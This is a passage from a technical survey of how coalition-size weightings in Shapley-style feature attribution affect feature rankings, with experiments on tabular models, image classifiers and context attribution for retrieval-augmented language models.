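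Kwon and Zou use an insertion test that measures distance from the original prediction. They rank features by the absolute size of their scores and define the area under the prediction recovery error curve, or AUP, as

AUP = Σ |f(x) − E[f(X) | the k highest-ranked features]|,

where k runs from 1 to d. A low AUP means that the first few features almost reproduce the prediction. Unlike the insertion area, AUP penalises an output that overshoots. In the three-feature example the output never exceeds its final value of 7, so the two agree: A, C, B has an AUP of 3, and the other two orders in the table have 6.

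These tests have the same problems as the removal method they use. Restoring an oval patch of pixels on a plain grey background can make a classifier report a balloon, which is why Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred background for insertion. But if a classifier copes well with blur, pixels deleted by blurring may look unimportant. Hama and colleagues describe a case where insertion into a blurred image suggests that a classification depends on many pixels, while deletion towards an adversarial image, one chosen to change the class with few edits, suggests that it depends on only a few. They consider both results correct because the tests measure different things.

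Hama and colleagues prove that the Shapley order gives the best insertion area for any increasing function of an additive model, such as a logistic regression, when a single reference input supplies the absent values. But every weighting of coalition sizes gives the same order in such a model, because a feature with a larger term adds more than one with a smaller term to every coalition that lacks both. With interactions, the Shapley order is not always the best. In their tests on house prices and particle physics data, a Shapley estimator did best overall among six methods, but most of the others use gradients, so the result is weak evidence about coalition sizes.

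### Two features, then a hundred

WeightedSHAP (Kwon and Zou, 2022) is the study that directly addresses which coalition sizes rank features best. Kwon and Zou begin with two correlated features and the models 1.5·x1 + x2 and 0.5·x1 + x2. They plot the inputs for which the Shapley value ranks first what is, judged by AUP, the wrong feature. Such inputs exist in every case they try, and they cover a larger region at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2.

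With only two features, AUP has one non-zero term. If feature 1 ranks first, that term is |v(both) − v(1)|, which is the absolute leave-one-out score of feature 2. Ranking the two features from largest to smallest absolute leave-one-out score therefore gives the best possible AUP for any model.

Take the first model with a correlation of 0.6 and the input (−1, 2), where the prediction is 0.5:

| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Ranked first by absolute score |
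|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | −2.1 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Shapley value | −2.7 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | −3.3 | 2.6 | 1 |

Knowing only x1 gives an expected output of −2.1, which is 2.6 away from the prediction. Knowing only x2 gives 3.8, which is 3.3 away, so feature 1 should rank first. With two features, the gap between their scores is v(2) − v(1) at both coalition sizes, so feature 2's score exceeds feature 1's by 5.9 on all three measures. The measures would therefore agree if the ranking used signed scores, and they can disagree only because it uses absolute values. For this model, the Shapley value ranks the wrong feature first for about 2.5% of inputs at a correlation of 0.2 and 9% at 0.6.

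In the larger and more informative experiment, Kwon and Zou generated 10,000 rows with 100 equally correlated features. The target depends on the first 20, with coefficients from 1.00 down to 0.81, plus noise. They fitted a linear model and computed exact scores for 100 new inputs, using their closed form for the average contributions. Leave-one-out recovered the predictions fastest, followed by the Shapley value and then the single-feature measure. The gap between leave-one-out and Shapley was wider at a correlation of 0.6 than at 0.2.

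The closed form explains this order. If the correlation is 0.6 and the other features' values sum to zero, a feature with value x scores approximately:

| Measure | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 11.26·x | 10.86·x |
| Shapley value | 1.60·x | 0.63·x |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00·x | 0 |

The single-feature measure ranks an unused feature above a used one if the unused feature's value is only 4% larger. Nearly all of each feature's score on this measure comes from the information it carries about the other 99. The first few features to enter a coalition already provide most of that information, so the unused feature's value must be about 2.5 times as large to rank higher on the Shapley value. Leave-one-out ranks all 20 relevant features first, and adding those 20 recovers the prediction almost fully.

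This setting suits leave-one-out because the model barely uses the 80 proxy features and none of the 20 relevant features has an exact copy. Leave-one-out would rank even the most important feature last if it had an exact copy.

### Noise at the largest size

Analysts rarely have exact scores. Kwon and Zou repeated the experiment with estimates, using a surrogate network for the value function and randomly sampling coalitions. Leave-one-out had the largest error of any coalition size at both correlations. They conclude that leave-one-out carries the most signal about the prediction but is the least stable.

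The error in leave-one-out scores must come from the surrogate, since each score involves only one coalition of other features and so has no sampling error. At middle sizes, averaging over many coalitions reduces this error. If the surrogate's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average contribution over 1,000 coalitions would have an error of about 0.004, while a leave-one-out score would have an error of 0.1 even if the full prediction were known exactly. Real surrogates make similar mistakes on similar coalitions, so averaging helps less than this.

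The result also partly reflects how Kwon and Zou measure error. They divide the difference between the true and estimated scores by whichever has the larger absolute value. If the true score is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.01, the relative error is 90%, although the estimate is off by only 0.009. Most of the 100 features have true leave-one-out scores close to zero, so tiny absolute errors produce large relative errors. These errors still matter for ranking if they place unused features above weak but relevant ones.

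### Weights chosen for each input

Kwon and Zou's solution is to learn the weights. For each input, WeightedSHAP tries a fixed list of weightings, computes the AUP of each resulting order and keeps the best. The paper counts 13 weightings but lists 12: the single-feature measure, leave-one-out and ten Beta Shapley weightings, one of which is the Shapley value. In the 100-feature experiment with correlation 0.6, the results were:

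| Method | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

The AUPs of leave-one-out and the Shapley value have standard errors of 0.06 and 0.08, so the gap between them is somewhat uncertain. WeightedSHAP's advantage is far larger, but as Kwon and Zou note, it cannot do worse than the Shapley value on this metric. WeightedSHAP chooses from a list of candidates that includes the Shapley value, and it chooses another candidate only if that candidate's AUP is at least as low.

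Picking the best of twelve weightings would lower the AUP even if no coalition size were more informative than any other. If all twelve were equally good on average and their AUPs at a given input varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest would average about 0.8 below the common mean. In practice the weightings produce related feature orders, so the effect is smaller, but the published comparison does not separate it from a real advantage. A stricter test would choose one weighting on some inputs and measure its AUP on others.

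A lower AUP is therefore not evidence for particular coalition sizes. WeightedSHAP may still be a good explanation method, since choosing an order that recovers the prediction quickly is a reasonable goal and AUP needs no labels.

The real-data experiments used boosted trees on four regression and four classification datasets. WeightedSHAP had lower recovery errors than both the Shapley value and the largest-contribution measure of Catav and colleagues, as it did with linear models and on four more classification datasets. Kwon and Zou also measured accuracy against the true labels as features were added. WeightedSHAP does not optimise this accuracy, so it was not guaranteed to do well, but it was usually more accurate with fewer features and at least comparable in the remaining cases.

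On data about aerofoil noise, WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with 10 features, which the Shapley order never matched. This is puzzling because both orders end with the same full set, so the error must be higher with all the features than with those 10. The explanation is probably that WeightedSHAP uses the original model's prediction to choose the order, so the choice of features can pass information about that prediction to the weaker surrogate. The accuracy results would then be less independent of the selection than they first appear.

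Kwon and Zou also added artificial columns, made by mixing the original features and adding noise, until each dataset had three times as many features. These columns add no information once the originals are known, so they favour measures that give weight to large coalitions. Kwon and Zou report that their preprocessing did not affect the main result. But on real data they compare WeightedSHAP only with the Shapley value and the largest-contribution measure, so we cannot tell how leave-one-out or another fixed weighting would have done.

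Li and colleagues, whose work on additive fits came up earlier, compared weightings without choosing one separately for each input. They explained small boosted-tree models on 12 datasets, with 100 inputs for each, and computed the insertion area from exact semivalues. The Banzhaf value beat the best of the same ten Beta Shapley weightings on eight datasets, even though picking the best of ten gave the Beta family an advantage. Many of the margins were small, such as 10.32 against 10.28. Still, the result suggests that middle coalition sizes deserve attention. None of WeightedSHAP's candidates concentrates on those sizes, and all except the Shapley value lean towards either small or large coalitions.

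### What the sizes cost

The leave-one-out scores for all d features require only d + 1 values of v, as do the single-feature scores. Exact Shapley values for a general model require all 2^d values.

Sampling reduces the computation. One random ordering of the features requires d + 1 coalition values and gives each feature one marginal contribution, at the coalition size set by its position in the ordering. WeightedSHAP instead samples every size for every feature. It puts the other features in a random order and measures what the feature adds after none of them, after the first, after the first two, and so on. A round requires up to 2d values per feature, or 20,000 in total for 100 features, and provides one sample for each feature's average contribution at each size. On a fraud dataset, this sampling took 20.7 seconds per input, while trying the weightings took 0.18 seconds.

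How many samples a weighting needs depends on how evenly it treats the sizes. Witter and colleagues compared estimators on datasets with at least 30 features, allowing 40 values of v per feature. The table gives the mean squared error, relative to the size of the true scores, for WeightedSHAP's sampler and for their own method with boosted trees:

| Weighting | WeightedSHAP's sampler | Tree-based method |
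|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.0027 | 0.00009 |
| Beta Shapley, α = β = 8 | 0.032 | 0.00006 |
| Weighted Banzhaf, t = 0.9 | 0.150 | 0.00038 |

The sampler's error is 56 times as large for the last weighting as for the Shapley value. Sampling evenly across coalition sizes wastes most of the samples when the weights concentrate on a few sizes. The tree-based method also does worse on the last weighting, but its error is still tiny. For Shapley values, averaged over eight datasets, the error from sampling by orderings was 11 times as large as the tree-based method's, and the error from Kernel SHAP, the most popular regression method, was 6.5 times as large. Kernel SHAP was more accurate with very few samples, because the trees need enough coalitions to train on.

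Decision trees allow exact computation without sampling, but rounding errors can make the results badly wrong. In *TreeGrad-Ranker*, Li, Yu and Low (2026) found that one fast Shapley algorithm could have 10^15 times the numerical error of their replacement, which also handles Beta Shapley weights with whole-number parameters.

When there are thousands of inputs to explain, a network can learn to predict the scores. In *FW-Shapley*, Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian (2025) trained a network to output Beta Shapley scores for every pixel of an image in a single pass. They used a weighted regression on coalitions, which requires no true scores as examples. The network scored 1,000 images in 1.42 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

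FW-Shapley's insertion area, based on classification accuracy, was on average 27% better than that of FastSHAP, a similar network that weights all coalition sizes equally. Panda and colleagues consider weights that favour large coalitions the relevant ones for images. The gain is consistent with that view, but it is a difference between two trained networks, not two sets of exact scores. The regression also assumes that neighbouring sizes have nearly equal weights. With α = 1 and β = 16, size 1 has 16 times the weight of size 0, so the approximation is poor for the smallest coalitions, although they have little weight overall.

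### Orders that scores cannot reveal

Even exact scores may not contain enough information to find the best order. Here are two games with three features, P, Q and R:

| Coalition | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 5 |
| Q | 2 | 4 |
| R | 1 | 1 |
| P, Q | 5 | 5 |
| P, R | 4 | 6 |
| Q, R | 3 | 5 |
| P, Q, R | 6 | 6 |

Shapley values alone don't determine the best order for inserting features. In both games, the Shapley values of P, Q and R are 3, 2 and 1. In the first game, every feature adds a fixed amount, so the best order is P, Q, R. In the second, Q adds nothing once P is present, so the best order is P, R, Q, which gives a sum of 17, compared with 16 for P, Q, R.

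Li and colleagues prove that this is a general problem with three or more features. They show that one can divide the possible orders into at least two groups so that, for any game and any group, some change to the game moves all the best insertion orders into that group without changing any Shapley value. The proof relies on the Shapley value being linear in v. Many changes to v leave the scores unchanged but still affect which order is best.

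Linearity also causes problems when games are added together. Li and colleagues give two four-player games for which the Shapley order is the best possible, but for the sum of the two games it is the worst possible. They found this example instantly by random search, which suggests that such cases are not especially rare among arbitrary games but doesn't show how common they are among trained models.

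Other weightings cannot remove the problem, because every semivalue is linear. With ten features, v has 1,024 values and a semivalue reduces them to ten scores. *TreeGrad-Ranker* considers the task of finding a set of features with a high output whose complement has a low output. Its experiments link this task closely to doing well on insertion and deletion together. The paper proves that, for any linear score and more than three features, there are two sets that the scores compare no better than a coin flip in the worst case over all games. This result, too, is about arbitrary games, and real models may be more predictable.

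The full sequence of average contributions retains more information than any one weighted average. In the second game above, Q's sequence is 4, 2, 0 and R's is 1, 1, 1, which shows that Q is redundant and R is not. In the first game, all three sequences are flat. But the sequences don't show which other feature makes Q redundant, so they may not be enough to find the best order when there are many features.

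Li and colleagues instead drop linearity. They keep the additive fit behind the Banzhaf value but minimise higher powers of the errors rather than their squares, which penalises large errors more heavily. With the fifth power, the feature order had a better insertion area than the Banzhaf order on 11 of the 12 datasets, though no method was best on all 12.

*TreeGrad-Ranker* searches directly for a good set of features. It gives each feature a probability of being present, then repeatedly adjusts these probabilities to raise the model's output on the chosen features and lower its output on the rest. Each feature's score accumulates its effect on this objective. The score therefore increasingly reflects the feature's effect alongside others that help, rather than in a random coalition of a fixed size. In tests on decision trees, the method performed significantly better than semivalues on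 both insertion and deletion.

### Why training data are different

In Kwon and Zou's earlier experiment on data valuation, small coalitions were best for detecting wrong labels. In WeightedSHAP, they note that small coalitions need not be best for features, where large coalitions can carry a stronger signal. A later test suggests that small coalitions are not always best for training data either.

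*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose a limited number of training examples that produce an accurate model. Taking the examples with the highest Shapley values sometimes worked no better than choosing at random. Identical examples have identical scores, so this rule selects them together, just as a semivalue cannot separate A from B. The rule did better after the researchers flipped some of the labels, because wrong labels tend to lower accuracy in almost any coalition.

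Their own method, NASH, calculates a separate Shapley value for each pair of a training example and a validation example. It then selects training examples one by one, giving less credit for improving predictions that the current selection already supports. They also replaced the Shapley values in this method with other semivalues:

| Weights | Result within NASH |
|---|---|
| Equal (Shapley) | Best overall |
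| Mostly small coalitions | Good when selecting few examples, worse when selecting many |
| Mostly large coalitions | Tended to be worse at every selection size |

Large coalitions are not informative even when the goal is to choose a large training set, and Tian and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why. First, examples that help a large training set may be poor choices at the start and may not work well with one another. Second, a single example barely changes a model trained on many others, so noise can swamp its contribution. Leave-one-out, which uses only the largest coalition, also did worse than the Shapley value.

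The second hypothesis is consistent with the different result in the 100-feature experiment, where leave-one-out did best with exact scores. In that experiment, each of the 20 relevant features had an effect that the other 99 could not fully replace, and this effect did not have to be estimated from the accuracy of retrained models.

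## Contributions by size in image classifiers and language models

In the film review, the word "but" lowered the sentiment score when it appeared alone and raised it when the other words were present. An average over coalition sizes hides this change of sign. Nagarajan and colleagues built image classifiers with the opposite pattern, in which one region of the image raises the correct class's score when little else is visible and can lower it when more is visible.

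### A red marker on dogs and some cats

ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, were trained to distinguish dogs, cats and birds. Every dog image had a red marker, as did 30% of the cat images and none of the bird images. The marker therefore mainly indicates a dog, but it also counts against a bird, which may be why it can raise the cat score when little of the cat is visible.

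They divided each cat image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. The value v(S) is the network's raw score for "cat" when only the patches in S are visible. For each image, they drew 2,000 random sets of patches outside the marker, which they call contexts, and measured how much adding the whole marker changed the cat score. Here a context is weak if its own cat score is in the lowest fifth for that image, and strong if it is in the highest fifth. The marker's mean contributions were:

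| Network | Weak contexts | Strong contexts |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.351 | −0.373 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.917 | −1.331 |

These averages cover 100 images per network. Nagarajan and colleagues kept only images in which the marker's mean contribution was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones, so the table shows how large the reversal is when it occurs, but not how often it occurs.

Weak and strong contexts probably differ more in which parts of the cat they show than in how many patches they contain. Each context included each patch outside the marker with probability 1/2, so if the marker covers four patches, about 95% of the contexts contain between 22 and 38 of the other 60.

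Ranking contexts by their own score also exaggerates the reversal. The marker's contribution to a context T is v(T with the marker) − v(T), so an unusually high v(T) both places T among the strong contexts and lowers the contribution. Suppose the scores with and without the marker have the same mean, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The marker has no effect on average, yet it appears to add 0.28 in the weakest fifth of contexts and subtract 0.28 in the strongest fifth.

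### Moving weight to larger contexts

A second experiment on the same images varies context size directly to test a consequence of average marginal monotonicity, the assumption that a region's average contribution never rises with coalition size. We treat the whole marker as one feature and write r_k for its average contribution to contexts of k patches.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, moving a semivalue's weight to larger sizes can never raise the marker's score. Each move replaces a higher or equal r_k with a lower or equal one. If W_k is the weight on all sizes below k before the change and W′_k is the weight afterwards, the score falls by

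Σ (r_{k−1} − r_k) × (W_k − W′_k),

where neither factor is ever negative. In the three-feature example, A has the sequence 4, 3, 0 and a Shapley value of 7/3. Moving the weight on size 0 to size 2 lowers A's score by 1 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/3 = 4/3, to 1.

The experiment compares semivalues with the least core, which divides v(all features) so that every coalition receives at least its own value. Where that is impossible, it makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. In the three-feature example, the least core gives 2 to A, 2 to B and 3 to C. A and B are each worth 4 alone, so each receives 2 less than its own value.

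The least core is closely related to leave-one-out, although it is not a semivalue because it does not average contributions. Let ε be the smallest achievable shortfall. The features outside a region must together receive at least their own value minus ε, so the region can receive at most its leave-one-out score plus ε. A region that lowers the score of the complete image therefore gets little or no credit if ε is small. In the example, A has a leave-one-out score of 0 and ε is 2, so A receives the maximum possible credit of 2.

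Nagarajan and colleagues computed the marker's score under five weighted Banzhaf values and subtracted its least-core score. The first column below gives the probability that each patch outside the marker is present:

| Probability | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.457 | 1.742 |
| 0.35 | 0.243 | 1.208 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.610 |
| 0.65 | −0.030 | 0.132 |
| 0.8 | −0.145 | −0.093 |

Beta Shapley weights gave the same pattern. With α = 4 and β = 1, which favour small contexts, the difference was 0.479 for ResNet-50 and 1.331 for ViT-B/16. With Shapley weights, it fell to 0.138 and 0.703. With α = 1 and β = 4, which favour large contexts, it fell further, to −0.171 and 0.069.

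The least-core score is the same in every row, so the change comes entirely from the marker's semivalue. This is good evidence that the marker's average contribution falls with context size in these images. The contribution may not fall at every step, because each weighted Banzhaf value averages over a range of sizes. A negative entry in the table means that the marker's semivalue is below its least-core score, not necessarily that the marker lowers the cat score.

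The least-core scores are less reliable than the semivalues. The 64 patches form too many coalitions to check, so the researchers used 6,400 random ones, each with about half the patches, plus the empty and full coalitions. The limit described above depends on one coalition, the complete image without the marker, which this sample would almost never include. The experiment therefore does not directly test their theorem about the gap between semivalues and the least core.

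A region that lowers the score of the complete image has, by definition, a negative leave-one-out score, so an analyst can find such a region without computing the least core. But Nagarajan and colleagues warn against relying only on large contexts, because this would hide the support that the region gives in small ones. The full sequence of averages shows both effects.

### Fires, flags and other natural regions

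The same researchers looked for similar regions in ordinary photographs, using Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which human annotators judged whether the features a network uses belong to the main object. They kept regions outside the main object that raised the score of the correct class in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones. This gave 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16, all in correctly classified images. For each network, they also selected 200 control regions that affected the score but did not show this reversal.

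| Network and region | Mean Shapley score | Mean least-core score | Regions where Shapley is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, reversal | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, control | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, reversal | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, control | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

In one photograph of a stove, adding the region that shows the fire to a strong context lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. The region's Shapley score was still 3.60, compared with 0.85 under the least core. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the region that shows a US flag to a strong context lowered the flagpole score from 9.87 to 7.05, and the region's Shapley score was 3.76.

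The Shapley value gives contexts of every size equal weight, so these scores correctly reflect contexts where the stove is hidden and fire is evidence for it. They would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the fire helps this prediction when the whole image is visible.

Here the researchers drew context sizes uniformly, so strong contexts probably tend to be larger, unlike in the marker experiment. They selected regions that showed the reversal, so the table can't show how common such regions are. They caution that the results don't describe ImageNet images in general.

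### Where average contributions change

A feature's average contribution changes from one size to the next by its mean pairwise interaction at that size (the slope identity). Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, measured how strong these interactions are in trained networks. For each context size k, they averaged the absolute value of I_k(i, j) over pairs of image patches and over images, then divided the result by its mean over all sizes.

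Interaction strength followed a U-shaped curve. Interactions were usually strong when the context contained fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the features, and weak when it contained about half. The pattern appeared in several convolutional image classifiers and in two small networks for tabular data. A follow-up, *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), found the same pattern in vision transformers, networks for three-dimensional shapes, and language models such as BERT and XLNet, which classified short texts.

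If interactions are weak at middle coalition sizes, a feature's average contribution changes little with each feature added at those sizes. Large changes can then occur only near the smallest and largest sizes, where the single-feature and leave-one-out measures are taken. That would make both measures poor guides to the feature's contribution at most other sizes. Strong interactions do not guarantee large changes, because a feature's positive interactions with some features can cancel its negative interactions with others.

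Small steps can also add up across middle-sized contexts, so these contexts are not necessarily interchangeable even when the curve is U-shaped. In an image with 200 patches, about 160 of the steps are between 10% and 90% of full size. The marker's weighted Banzhaf score fell by 0.60 for ResNet-50 and 1.84 for ViT-B/16 as the probability rose from 0.2 to 0.8, with substantial falls throughout that range.

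The follow-up explains the curve by how varied the contexts are. For n features, the number of possible contexts of size k for a given pair is C(n−2, k), which is largest near the middle. During training, different contexts push the network's parameters in different directions, so their average effect is weak. With some assumptions about these effects, the strength of learning at size k is proportional to

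(n − k − 1) / √C(n−2, k).

This formula fits the measured curves only if one replaces n with a much smaller effective number of features, on the grounds that networks learn redundant features. The measurement itself may also contribute to the U shape. I_k(i, j) is an average over contexts, so weak average interactions at middle sizes could mean that strong positive and negative interactions in individual contexts cancel each other. The slope of the average contributions is small either way, but with cancellation, a feature's effect could vary greatly among contexts of the same size.

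The curve also depends on how the network is trained. Deng and colleagues added loss terms that encourage or suppress interactions at chosen sizes, and these changed the curve as intended. Networks that relied on small contexts generalised and resisted adversarial attacks better, while those that relied on large contexts fitted the training data more closely.

### Passages in a prompt

Many language-model systems search a collection of documents and add the most relevant ones to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Context attribution treats the passages in the prompt, which can be documents, paragraphs or sentences, as features and scores each by its influence on the answer. The value v(S) is usually the log-probability that the model assigns to its original answer when the prompt contains only the passages in S.

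Removing a passage from a prompt is simpler than removing a patch from an image. The shorter prompt is still ordinary text, so the passage doesn't have to be replaced with anything like a grey square or a sample of plausible values. The empty coalition is also a meaningful input, because it is the question without any supporting documents.

*TracLLM* (2025) describes all three measures for this setting and notes that the single-feature measure works when one text alone can lead to the output. *PICASO* (2025) compares the two extremes of coalition size, leave-one-out and scoring each passage alone, on the question-answering dataset MSMARCO, using the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba2 model. Leave-one-out was more precise at finding the passage most relevant to an answer.

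Leave-one-out needs only d + 1 runs of the model, but that is still a lot of computation for a long document. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) makes it more than 300 times faster by combining several shortcuts. It reuses computations for the parts of the prompt before the removed passage, scores whole paragraphs before scoring sentences in the highest-scoring ones, and uses a small model in place of a large one. For sentences in HotpotQA, a dataset of questions whose answers draw on several paragraphs, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one.

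Scoring whole paragraphs first assumes that the score for removing a paragraph is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. In HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. This supports the shortcut, but it is weak evidence that sentences do not interact. If an answer needs two sentences in the same paragraph, removing either one can have as much effect as removing the whole paragraph, so the sum is twice the paragraph's score. If the two sentences are duplicates, removing either one has no effect, so the sum is zero. A few relevant paragraphs among many irrelevant ones could produce a high correlation even if some sums were wrong in these ways.

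Liu and colleagues also compared AttriBoT with ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the resulting values of v. If each passage is present with probability 1/2, this is the additive fit that gives the Banzhaf value, apart from a penalty that pushes small scores to zero. AttriBoT matched leave-one-out scores as closely as ContextCite did, with far less computation. But leave-one-out was the target, so the comparison does not show that leave-one-out is a better measure. *MaxShapley* (2025) has a similar limitation, since one of its tests ranks methods by how closely they match full Shapley values. Both papers also compare their scores with human annotations, which avoids this circularity.

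Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used a test that does not assume either measure. For each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries, they gave the model ten documents: five relevant, four on the same topic but unhelpful, and one unrelated. For several values of k, they used exhaustive search to find the k documents whose joint removal lowered v the most, then counted how many of these were among each method's k highest-scoring documents.

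The table averages their results over three models, Qwen 3B, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B:

| Method | Subsets evaluated | Precision, k = 2 | Precision, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| ContextCite | 64 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Kernel SHAP | 64 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Beta Shapley | 64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

For k = 1, leave-one-out would always be right, because it measures exactly the quantity being tested. It is much worse at finding groups, and for k = 5 it is only slightly better than chance. ContextCite and Kernel SHAP nearly match exact Shapley values using a sixteenth of the subsets. Since ContextCite approximates the Banzhaf value, this result supports including contexts in which several documents are missing, but it is not a clear reason to prefer equal weights. Beta Shapley's low precision may be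 due as much to its sampling method as to its weights, because it improved little even with 100 samples.

### Repeated passages

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. Like other duplicates, passages that contain the same fact can all have leave-one-out scores near zero.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common such repetition is. In 19.5% of test questions from MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDFs, a required fact also appeared outside the location that the dataset marks as the evidence, often because a sentence repeated a value from a chart. For questions about financial reports, the share was more than half.

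They then gave four models six pages from such a document and covered either the marked evidence or every known copy of the fact. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct:

| Model | Fact with copies, marked evidence covered | Fact with copies, all covered | Fact without copies, marked evidence covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86% | 31% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 77% | 31% | 20% |
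| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76% | 20% | 11% |

For 41–56% of the correct answers with copies, covering the marked evidence changed nothing, although covering every copy made the answer wrong. Leave-one-out would score the evidence at zero in these cases. Each model had only 25 to 32 such answers, and the researchers selected the facts for the experiment, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap is large in all four models. Some answers stayed correct even when every known copy was covered, mostly for Qwen2.5-VL-7B because the value was still visible in a picture or logo.

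The researchers also ran ContextCite on the text-only model. Text blocks with the marked evidence scored 32.8 on average if the fact had no copy and 10.1 if it did. All the copies together scored 30.6, almost the same as a single block with no copy. This is close to what the Banzhaf value predicts for two exact duplicates, where each gets half the credit because it contributes only when the other is absent, which happens half the time. Some facts had more than one copy, which may be why the marked block received less than half. Individual block scores were only moderately stable between runs with 64 and 128 random subsets, so the averages are more reliable than any single score.

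Splitting the credit avoids scores of zero, but it can still push evidence down the ranking. The marked block's average rank was 2.7 without copies and 13.0 with them. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend removing all copies of a fact together. Their automatic version uses a vision-language model to find other regions that contain the same fact, then covers them all. In the three models tested on the full comparison, this reduced the share of surviving answers from 76–86% to 32–38%. Covering every block with a known copy reduced it to 20–24%.

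Nematov and colleagues tested near-duplicate documents using questions about invented places, so that the model could not answer from memory. In one example, two documents describe, in different words, the same greeting in the town of Blimpton: touching elbows while saying a phrase. The document placed first in the prompt received the higher score in both orders.

The reported position bias may partly be correct attribution. In both orders, the model's answer copied the wording of the first document. The value v is the log-probability of that exact answer, so the document with the matching wording supports it more. A value function that measured the answer's meaning instead of its wording might give the two documents more equal scores.

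### Answers that need two passages

Nematov and colleagues built two other kinds of question, again with 20 examples of each. In complementary questions, each of two documents supplies half of the answer. For example, the answer might be the professions of two people, with one profession given in each document. Every method they tested gave high scores to both documents.

They conclude that the scores cannot distinguish complementary documents from duplicates, since in both cases one document scores high and the other slightly lower. This is true of any single measure, but comparing scores across coalition sizes can distinguish the two cases. A duplicate adds much less once its copy is present, so its leave-one-out score is far below its single-feature score. A document that contains its own half of the answer adds about the same whether or not the other document is present.

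The other kind of question needs two steps. To find the weather in the capital of an invented country, the model needs one document that names the capital and another that gives the weather there. If each document were useless without the other, they would contribute equally at every size, and every semivalue would give them equal scores. In the experiment, however, all methods gave a much higher score to the document with the final answer, whichever document came first.

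The likely cause is again the value function, v. In one example, the question is what salary the most popular actor on an invented planet earns. One document identifies the actor as Lyra Vael, and the other gives her name and salary. The model's answer includes both the name and the salary, so the second document alone can make it much more likely, even though that document does not show that she is the most popular actor. Reweighting coalition sizes cannot fix this, because v measures how likely a document makes the words of the answer, whether or not it justifies them.

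### Answers the model already knows

Real questions often concern facts that the model learned in training, so its memory acts like a copy of the passage that nobody can remove. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether attribution scores can distinguish answers that come from the prompt from those that come from memory. They changed a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, and asked the question again. The model was using the passages if it gave the changed fact, and its memory if it repeated the original.

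Abbas and colleagues found that across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory. Leave-one-out scores separated these answers from the rest only weakly. The probability that the score correctly ordered a random pair of answers, one from each group, ranged from 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the model's output at the exact position of the disputed date with and without all the passages did better, with an average of 0.79.

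Other weightings of the sizes are unlikely to solve the problem. Suppose a model gives the correct date a probability of 0.90 without any passages and 0.95 with any set that includes the date. A passage can then add at most ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 to the log-probability, whatever the coalition size and whether or not the model took the date from the passage. If the probability without passages were 0.01, the same passage would add 4.55. The score therefore depends heavily on what the model learned in training. Changing the date in the passage shows whether the model's answer comes from the passage or from training, because the two then support different answers.
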